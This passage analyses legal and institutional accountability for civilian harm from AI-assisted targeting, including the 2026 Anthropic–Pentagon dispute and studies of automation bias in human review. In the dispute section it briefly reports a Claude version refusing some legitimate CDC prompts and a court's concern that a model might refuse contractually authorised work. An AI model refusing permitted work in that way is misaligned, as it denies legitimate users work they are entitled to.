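Rebecca Crootof, an American law professor, proposed a way to compensate victims when nobody is guilty of a crime. In *War Torts* (2016), she argued that autonomous weapons could cause serious violations of the law of war that nobody intended, and that states should be liable for these violations as torts. A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer pays damages. In a 2022 article with the same title, she extended the idea to civilian harm from any weapon, including harm from lawful attacks. Individuals could still be punished under war crimes law.

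Under the broader proposal, the families would have to show only that the state's attack caused the deaths, not that the officer was careless or that the check was feasible. A state that expects to pay also has a financial reason to prevent mistakes, but only if the payments are large enough. Suppose that keeping target records up to date costs $10 million a year and prevents 20 mistaken strikes, each of which would kill ten people. At $6,000 a death, updating the records saves the army $1.2 million in payments, which is less than the updates cost. At $100,000 a death, it saves $20 million.

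Critics could object that these payments put a price on killing civilians. A rich state might treat them as an ordinary cost of war, and paying for lawful and unlawful deaths alike could blur the difference between the two. But states already make condolence payments, and a higher price is better for civilians than a very low one. Keeping criminal penalties for intentional attacks would preserve some of that difference.

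Another objection is that an enemy could increase the compensation the other side owes by hiding among civilians. A tribunal could reduce the payment or make both sides contribute, but it would then have to investigate fault, which strict liability is supposed to avoid. The hardest problem is getting states to consent, because those that carry out the most air strikes would pay the most and have little reason to join.

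### Suing the company

In the United States, a company that supplied the software has strong protection from liability. *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988) concerned a Marine helicopter co-pilot, David Boyle, who drowned after a crash because he could not get out through an escape hatch that opened outwards. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that a military supplier is not liable for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned the government of dangers that the supplier knew about and the government did not.

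These conditions are hard to apply to machine learning. The Pentagon can specify how accurate a system must be, but neither it nor the company writes down the patterns that the system learns from examples. If software learned to treat peaceful gatherings as command posts, the families could argue that nobody had approved that design. The company would reply that the military had tested and accepted the product. The duty to warn is more useful to the families, because a company could lose the defence if it knew that its software never checked the age of a record but did not tell the military.

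Victims of combat face a further barrier because US federal law bars suits over the military's combatant activities in time of war. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court rejected claims by families of passengers on Iran Air 655 against the United States and companies that had helped to build the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes. The court held that the bar also protected the manufacturers, because they owed no duty of care to people against whom the military directed force. The families at the clinic would meet the same argument. Contractors are more exposed to liability when they disregard the military's instructions, but that is very different from supplying a system whose faulty recommendation an officer approved.

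The International Criminal Court can't try a company because it has jurisdiction only over people. An executive could in principle be guilty of assisting a crime, but ordinarily only if someone committed or attempted one.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A developer can also try to restrict what its customers do. In 2026 two such restrictions led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over Anthropic's model Claude. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) is the fullest public record of the dispute and quotes both sides' documents.

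Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon permitted foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". The Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy made "any lawful use" standard wording in AI contracts (Defense One, 2026). Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Under Secretary Emil Michael that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare and that existing law did not account for what AI could do in surveillance. He offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

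Pentagon spokesman Sean Parnell denied any interest in mass surveillance of Americans or in autonomous weapons without human involvement, according to DW. The Pentagon objected to a supplier setting the limits. On 24 February Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. Three days later he accused Anthropic of trying to seize such power over military operations, and directed the Pentagon to designate the company a supply chain risk, a label that excludes a company from certain defence work. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products.

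Anthropic replied that operational decisions belonged to the military and that its two exceptions concerned broad areas of use. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that the limits in Anthropic's terms were purely contractual. The company could not see how the Pentagon used Claude, and could not alter a deployed model or shut it down. It therefore would not know that a strike was about to happen and could not veto it.

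One of Michael's claims describes something closer to a veto. In a memo justifying the designation, he wrote that Anthropic had demanded "an approval role in the operational decision chain". He later explained that its leaders had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to request an exception to a limit. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought to restrict operational decisions except through its usage policies. A company that only sets a fixed ban takes no part in any particular mission, but if it took calls requesting exceptions during operations, it would have to judge each mission from what the caller told it and would share responsibility for what followed.

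The courts reached opposite results because, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, the Pentagon made two designations under different statutes. On 27 August the district court ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. It held that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism and that the designation before the court was unlawful, although the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might design Claude to refuse work that the department considered authorised by contract. The majority did not think the company needed a bad motive to be a supply chain risk.

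The two courts' views of the technology conflict less than they seem to, because a company that can't access a deployed model could still train the next one to refuse certain tasks. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic helped fix the problem. The district court noted, however, that the Pentagon tests each new model before using it, and that nothing suggested Anthropic had introduced the limitations maliciously.

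On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). It argued that the September ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the full court would probably agree to rehear the case because it had reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. No decision had been reported by early December. The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its systems and out of its contractors' work for it.

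Whoever wins, contractual limits will do little for the people in the clinic. Their families are not parties to the contract and could not enforce it. These limits can keep a technology out of whole areas of use, which matters, but they can't ensure that anyone checks a target. A ban on autonomous warfare, for example, would presumably not cover a strike that an officer had approved, even if the officer took only two seconds.

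### Inquiries without records

Official inquiries can examine decisions that courts never reach. The Pentagon's inspector general reviewed the department's civilian harm programmes in May 2026. Such a review can cover an institution's staffing and procedures, which a court-martial of one officer would largely ignore. An inspector general can only recommend changes, but Congress controls the budget and can change the law. A hearing such as the one on AI targeting that Oliverio reported in September can make officials explain themselves in public, but they can explain only what they know or can find out.

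Sometimes a state can't determine whether AI was involved in a strike. In *AI Warfare Is Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, Hehir (2026) writes that when the Pentagon was asked about reported AI-enabled strikes that killed civilians in Iraq in 2024, it said it could not determine whether AI had been used. Hehir campaigns for limits on AI weapons, and her account is second-hand. However, an American official told Bloomberg in February 2024 that computer vision had helped find targets for strikes in Iraq and Syria that month. If Hehir is referring to those strikes, the military knew it was using AI in the operation but could not connect its use to particular deaths.

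A missing record causes trouble for every kind of claim, though not equally.

| Route | What a claimant or prosecutor must show | Records needed |
|---|---|---|
| Command responsibility | A subordinate's crime, and what the commander knew or should have known | What reviewers saw, and which warnings reached him |
| State responsibility | A breach by the state's forces | Which checks were feasible, and whether anyone made them |
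| War torts | That the state's attack caused the harm | Strike logs, and proof of AI use if the scheme covers only AI |
| Company liability | A defect that contributed to the harm | The software version, its specification, its input and its output |

The broader version of war torts would have the advantage of needing the fewest records. A scheme limited to autonomous weapons or AI would lose much of this advantage, because a state could avoid paying by keeping no record of what its software had done. The other routes create the same incentive wherever the claimant has to prove the case. Judges can sometimes assume that evidence a party destroyed would have counted against it, but this is harder when the evidence was never created. Secrecy can have a similar effect even when good records exist, as the families of the children killed at Minab have found while the Pentagon withholds its report.

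### Does sharing responsibility dilute it?

If the officer, the commander, the state and the company can all be responsible, each may seem to be responsible for less. In 1980, the political theorist Dennis Thompson called a version of this the problem of many hands, in which so many officials contribute to what a government does that it is hard to say who is responsible for the result.

Two people can each be fully to blame for the same act. If they plan a murder and carry it out together, each is guilty of murder, and neither's sentence is halved because the other took part. The same is true of the officer who sees ambulances and the commander who has told her to ignore them. She may deserve less blame because he put pressure on her, but not because he shares the guilt. Compensation differs in that, although a court can make several wrongdoers each liable for the whole loss, the families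 should recover it only once.

People's sense of duty seems to weaken when others share it. In a 1968 experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Bibb Latané, students were talking over an intercom when one speaker appeared to have a seizure. Of the students who thought nobody else could hear, 85 per cent reported it before the seizure ended, compared with 31 per cent of those who thought four others were listening. If five real listeners had each acted independently at that lower rate, the chance of at least one reporting it would have been 84 per cent, almost the same as with a single listener.

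The benefit of extra reviewers could disappear in the same way. Suppose an analyst, a lawyer and a commander would each catch 60 per cent of wrongful strikes alone. If they stayed as careful when working together and made independent mistakes, they would catch about 94 per cent between them. If each relaxed because of the other two and caught only 26 per cent, their combined rate would be about 60 per cent, no better than one careful person's. Giving each reviewer something different to check, such as the age of the record or the building's present use, would make it harder to assume that somebody else had done it. If all three read the same outdated record, they will probably miss the same mistake however careful they are.

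## What would make a veto effective and the blame fair?

The reviewing officer can use her veto well only if she notices that a recommendation is wrong and is free to reject it. An army could help with both by changing her screen, her workload, her training and what happens to her after she refuses. Most of the evidence for such changes comes from civilian work, such as flying and baggage screening. Each change also takes time or staff, or leads her to reject more lawful targets.

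### Information from outside the system

Petrov had a reason for doubt that did not come from the satellites. The officer would have a similar advantage if her screen showed a recent image that the system had not used, and if headquarters compared every address with a list of protected sites. Getting a fresh image takes up a drone or satellite, and a mobile target may be gone by the time the image arrives. A building will still be there in an hour, but the people the army wants to hit may have left.

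Having good information within reach does not ensure that a person will catch a system's mistakes. Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students did tasks that simulated flying an aircraft. Half of them had an automated aid that announced events and told them how to respond. They knew that the aid could be wrong and that their gauges and other instruments never were. The aid failed to announce six events, and these students missed an average of 2.44 of them, compared with 0.18 for students without it. For six other events, it gave instructions that the instruments showed were wrong, and the students followed an average of 3.92 of them. Over all 100 events, though, students with the aid did slightly better, with about 89 correct responses against 84.

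These students were also steering towards a moving target, so looking at the gauges took attention away from steering. Making the check easier may therefore matter as much as making it possible. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem unaided. This is a reason to show the officer the date of the record beside the recommendation instead of behind a click.

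The wording on the screen may matter too. In *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making*, 438 clinicians and 516 other people decided whether to send medical help or the police to mental health emergencies. They chose the police more often for African-American or Muslim men when a biased AI recommended what to do, but their decisions stayed as unbiased as without the AI when it only flagged features of the case. A targeting system could likewise report "vehicles at night, record nine years old" without recommending a strike. The officer would have to do more of the reasoning herself, which is slower, and she might benefit less from the system when it was right.

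Several sources can still agree on something false. In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ramos (2026) recalls leading an American Ranger platoon in Afghanistan in 2009. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised fire on what turned out to be the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded. The intercepts may have led the snipers to expect an enemy, in which case the reports were less independent than they seemed. Ramos thinks software that flagged contradictions between sensors might have helped him.

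### A first judgement before the advice

The officer could also write down what she thinks the building is before she sees the system's answer. Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024), in *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, tested this with 150 people in Spain who judged criminal cases from witness testimony. Each participant rated the probability of guilt as high, medium or low, and in one of three cases a supposed AI contradicted the testimony. In that case, 66 per cent of those who judged before seeing the AI's answer gave the rating the testimony supported, compared with 37 per cent of those who saw the answer first.

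The advantage did not last once the people who had judged first saw the AI's wrong answer and had to confirm or change it. Only 43 per cent then gave the right rating. Just 10 of the 74 people in this group complied with the AI, and another 32 gave the middle rating. A second experiment, with 260 people and nine cases, found the same loss of accuracy.

Wrong advice therefore seems to have left many people unsure without persuading them. Agudo and colleagues suggest that the person should decide and the AI should give the second opinion, with a third party to settle disagreements. At the headquarters, the officer would then be unable to change her own "probably civilian" to an approval just because the software disagreed.

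The method does not work everywhere. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people who assessed psychiatric patients' risk of violence, in which three ways of forcing them to think first all failed to reduce bias. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), users often find the most effective methods frustrating, and too much interruption can lower performance. In targeting, the officer also knows that a building is in her queue because something picked it out, so she has received a kind of advice before she begins. The headquarters could mix in buildings that the system did not recommend, but she would have to spend time on those too.

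### Review time and a cap on recommendations

A cap on the number of recommendations per person is better than a minimum review time, because the officer can then spend twenty minutes on a building she is unsure about and two minutes on an obvious tank. A minimum review time would prevent her from approving a strike until, for example, five minutes had passed, but she might spend those minutes just waiting for the button to unlock.

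*Bias in the Loop* (2025) cites research showing that people stay closer to an AI's suggestion when they have less time to decide. But *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), on automation bias in pathology, notes that findings on time pressure conflict and that its effect may depend on the task. More time would not help an officer who had nothing to check the recommendation against.

Air traffic control already adjusts workloads during a shift. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes supervisors who monitor how busy each sector of airspace is, then split the crowded sectors and merge the quiet ones. A targeting headquarters could move work between reviewers in the same way, though it would also need permission to slow the system down when everyone was busy.

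When an officer must approve each strike (in the loop), capping the officer's workload means the army loses any target that disappears from the queue before review. When the system strikes unless the officer vetoes it (on the loop), the cap helps only if the army also limits how many strikes the system may start. Neither rule suits a ship with a missile thirty seconds away. In that case, the useful judgement comes earlier, when a commander decides whether the defences may fire automatically and at what.

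### A second reviewer

A second reviewer adds little if each reviewer relaxes because the other is there. Cymek (2024), in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*, tested whether people relax when they know someone else is checking too. Her participants searched images for rare targets in a simulated mammogram-reading task, either alone or as the first or second of two inspectors.

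When the second inspector could not see the first one's marks, neither inspector reduced their effort. The pairs found more targets than people working alone, but also raised more false alarms. When the second inspector could see the marks, the second searched for less time and raised fewer false alarms than the first. These pairs also found more targets than people working alone.

A second person may add little when both supervise the automation at the same time. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found in 2000 that two-person crews were as likely as individuals to follow wrong automated instructions and to miss events that the automation did not flag. Cymek cites a study of a simulated chemical plant in which pairs together checked no more of the automation's decisions than one person alone. The officer's colleague should therefore work separately, without seeing her answer, and preferably from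 a different source.

A second veto also stops more lawful strikes. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and that each reviewer rejects 70 per cent of the wrong ones and 10 per cent of the sound ones. If either reviewer can stop a strike and they judge independently, adding the second stops 21 more wrongful strikes and 81 more sound ones. Sending disagreements to a third person could recover some of those 81, but it would take more time and let some wrongful strikes through again.

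### Training and planted errors

Warning people about automation bias helps with only part of the problem. In Skitka, Mosier and Burdick's experiment, training that included this warning reduced the number of wrong instructions people followed, but not the number of events they missed when the system failed to alert them. It might lead the officer to question a proposed strike on a clinic, but not to notice a clinic next door to the target that the software had failed to label.

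The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) suggests accurate expectations of how a system performs as one remedy. General distrust is no substitute. The students in Skitka's study followed most of the aid's wrong instructions, yet afterwards they underestimated its accuracy, putting it at about 82 per cent when it was 94. The officer needs to know when the system fails, for example that it never checks whether a record is out of date.

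Armed forces can also unintentionally train people to err in a particular direction. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita contrast the Army's Patriot training, which critics said relied on rote drills, with the Navy's approach to Aegis, which involved several qualified sailors in identifying each aircraft. A 1991 Navy manual warned that the identification equipment might malfunction, but it also told crews to assume that an aircraft was an enemy if time was short and they could not get the correct response. Sailors who followed the manual would fire despite knowing that a missing response might be a malfunction. The three recommend setting qualification standards for users and requalifying them when a system changes. Meeting these standards takes people away from their posts, and it will lead them to pass up lawful targets if it makes them warier without making them better at spotting errors.

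Real threats are rare at airports, so screening software adds pictures of guns, knives or bombs to X-ray images of passengers' bags. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats more common, gives screeners feedback and measures how many they detect. According to *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, people detect a smaller share of targets when 2 per cent of images contain one than when 50 per cent do. They also raise fewer false alarms when targets are rare, so planting errors in a military system's recommendations would probably make the officer reject more correct recommendations as well as more wrong ones.

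An army could plant outdated records and misplaced coordinates in exercises to test how often the officer catches them. If she caught 24 of 30, her score would be 80 per cent, though her true rate could plausibly be from about 63 to 90 per cent. The score would cover only the kinds of mistake her instructors had thought of. Planting errors among live recommendations would be more realistic but dangerous. If she approved a planted error, a weapon could be sent to a real address, and she might mistake real ambulances for part of a test.

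### Logs of what she saw and did

An inquiry can't reconstruct the officer's ninety seconds from her memory alone. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied airline pilots in simulated flights and found that they tended to "remember" expected cues that had not been there. A log should therefore record what the screen displayed, which files she opened and when, what she decided, and which software version she was using.

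The log should also record the commander's orders about pace and the number of recommendations waiting. Without these, the operator could easily become a "moral crumple zone", blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent. Marijan argues in *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?* that states should document decisions by operators, commanders and legal advisers in a form that outsiders can review. She cites Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student killed by a US strike in Iraq in 2024. *The Independent* and the monitoring group Airwars identified him as the first publicly known victim of a strike in which officials had acknowledged using AI-assisted targeting. With good logs and a duty to disclose them, his family would not have had to depend on journalists for this information.

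Logs may do little to make the officer more careful. When Mosier and colleagues told pilots they would have to account for their performance, it made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did check the automation more and make fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people to begin with. Automatic logging takes almost none of the officer's time. Writing down reasons takes longer, and any rule requiring it should be the same for approvals and refusals.

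### Protection for people who refuse

None of this helps an officer who sees the ambulances but fears for her career. Marijan argues that operators need authority and institutional support to question an AI's advice, as well as training and time. No study seems to have directly tested whether protecting military reviewers changes what they reject, so the case for protecting them rests mainly on reasoning about incentives.

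American law forbids reprisals against service members who report suspected violations of the law to Congress, an inspector general or their chain of command. Rejecting a target during routine work may not count as such a report. An army could add a rule that a good-faith refusal never lowers a performance rating, and have someone outside the unit examine any decision to reassign a reviewer after repeated refusals. A superior could still overrule the reviewer, but he would have to sign for the strike himself and write down what he knew that she did not.

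The protection should not cover an officer who rejects every target to avoid risk, or who never looks at the targets. Checking a sample of refused targets would identify these officers, and would also show how many lawful targets officers were refusing because of the rule.

### The post, redesigned

Suppose the headquarters adopts all of this. The officer now gets at most six recommendations an hour. She sees a recent image and the dated record, writes down what she thinks the building is, and only then sees the system's assessment. A colleague who can't see her answer checks the building's current use from another source. If either of them thinks the building is civilian, the strike waits for a third person to decide. If nobody decides, the strike does not happen.

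To keep up with 40 recommendations an hour, the headquarters would need seven people in her post, seven more to check their work, and someone to settle disagreements. With only one pair, it could review six an hour and the other 34 would have to wait. The loss would be large if most of those 34 were lawful and urgent targets, but small if they were buildings that had stood there for years.

The clinic would probably survive if the image showed ambulances or the other source knew that the building had changed hands. A clinic in an unmarked house, missing from every list, might still be hit. The reviewers could also identify a target correctly and approve a strike that kills too many people nearby, because the commander's limits allowed it or the software's estimate was too low. And the commander might suspend the cap on the first day of a war, so it would be safer if only someone outside his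 command could do that.

The new post would also make it fair to blame the officer if she approved a strike without looking at the image, because the pace, the screen and the fear of reprisal would no longer excuse her. She would not deserve blame if she did everything the post requires and the clinic was still hit.

### Three policies

Some people want to strengthen the review of each strike. An article in War on the Rocks argues that Western armies can't keep their present form of oversight at machine speed, but should redesign it rather than abandon it. Under British doctrine, a legal adviser considers whether a strike would be lawful, and a policy adviser considers whether it would be wise. In the article's example, an enemy commander is a lawful target but is in secret talks about a ceasefire. Killing him might end the talks, and no algorithm can settle whether that is worth it. The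 article proposes using a second AI as a "red team" to challenge every recommendation on legal, ethical and strategic grounds before a person decides. This could help with arguments that hurried staff would overlook, but an AI that read the same outdated record would find nothing wrong with striking the clinic.

In an essay for West Point's Modern War Institute, the management professor Michael Santoro argues against relying on a live override for safety. His example is a report that links a white van to a threat. Soldiers who see a white van must judge from its movements and timing whether it carries explosives or a family. Santoro argues that a model can learn any cues regular enough to guide a soldier, and that a frightened soldier is unlikely to do better in a situation too new for the model. Any rule must trade missed threats against dead civilians, and he wants leaders to make that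 trade in advance, through doctrine and rules of engagement. Operators would watch for signs that the whole system was failing rather than second-guess individual strikes.

Leaders would have to decide how likely a bomb must be before such a rule allows firing. A simple version would minimise expected deaths. If missing a bomb would kill ten people and hitting the wrong van would kill four, it would allow firing whenever the chance of a bomb exceeded 4/14, or about 29 per cent. But a van with a 30 per cent chance of carrying a bomb is probably harmless, and the law does not allow an attack on that basis. Santoro would build legal limits into the system, so the threshold would have to be much higher, and whoever chose it could later have to defend it.

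*The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* (Kahn, 2025) gives an example that favours Santoro. US Navy F/A-18 pilots keep their hands off the control stick during a catapult launch from a carrier, because the computer sets the angle and a pilot's correction makes a crash more likely. But a launch is much the same each time, and engineers can measure everything that matters. Ramos, writing for the same institute as Santoro, accepts that autonomous weapons may work at high altitude or on the open ocean, but not in close ground combat, where a child by the road might be playing, hurt or planting a bomb.

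Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on basing targeting decisions on any AI system until states have rules and guarantees in place. These would exclude unreliable data and data gathered in violation of people's rights, keep the speed and scale of operations within what users can mentally handle, and ensure an informed, deliberate decision whenever force is used. States would also have to make the systems predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. The obvious objections are that an enemy may not stop using AI this way, and that people working without AI could have bombed the clinic from the same record. Human Rights Watch worries that AI multiplies such mistakes and that armies gradually come to accept less protection for civilians.

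### Where they disagree

| | Strengthen each review | Decide earlier | Moratorium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can people catch errors at speed? | Yes, with redesigned oversight | Not reliably | Not when the pace exceeds what they can mentally handle |
| Can testing foresee the errors? | Not enough to replace review | Well enough to be the main safeguard | Only in part |
| Does each death need its own decision? | Yes | No, a prior rule can cover it | Yes |

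Santoro's argument about speed is strongest against an officer who has "no more information than the system itself possesses". An officer with a recent image has more, so the argument applies much better to the original post than to the redesigned one. Santoro's alternative, an operator who watches for unusual patterns, can also miss individual mistakes. If a system normally makes ten mistakes in 1,000 strikes, the operator will not notice an eleventh, such as the strike on the clinic.

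Testing can measure how often a system mistakes a bus for a tank, and it can show that the software ignores the age of records if someone thinks to test for that. It can't show which record will be wrong in three years, and Human Rights Watch adds that data from one war may be a poor test for another. Santoro's policy would therefore need continuing checks on the data as well as approval before the system enters service.

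The last disagreement would remain even if everyone agreed about the facts. Suppose a well-tested system that fires by rule would kill ten civilians by mistake, and a system in which a person decides on each strike would kill fifteen. Someone who cares only about the number of deaths would choose the first system, while someone who thinks a person must judge each attack might still choose the second. The second choice would require justifying the five extra deaths to the families.

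Each policy also changes who can fairly answer for the clinic. If the army strengthens review, the officer answers for the checks she had the means to make, and the commander for her workload and for any refusal he overrules. This is fair only if the army provides the time, information and protection.

Under Santoro's policy, everyone from the engineer to the leader who authorised the system is responsible according to their fault. An engineer who ignored a known defect is more responsible than one who followed sound procedures in good faith, and a procurement officer who skipped the proper checks is more responsible than one who made them. The officer would answer for missing signs of a general breakdown, but not for one strike she had no real means of judging. If everyone had acted carefully, there might be nobody to blame, and the state should then compensate the families without waiting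 to find a culprit.

During a moratorium, a commander who still based a strike on AI would be responsible for that choice. If he obeyed the moratorium and his staff chose the clinic by hand from the same file, the people who failed to check the file would be responsible for the deaths, much as they would have been before the software existed. Human Rights Watch also wants victims to have accessible ways to obtain redress, and technology companies to scrutinize more closely how armed forces use their products. Those demands would still matter after the moratorium ended, when the officer might be using the system again.
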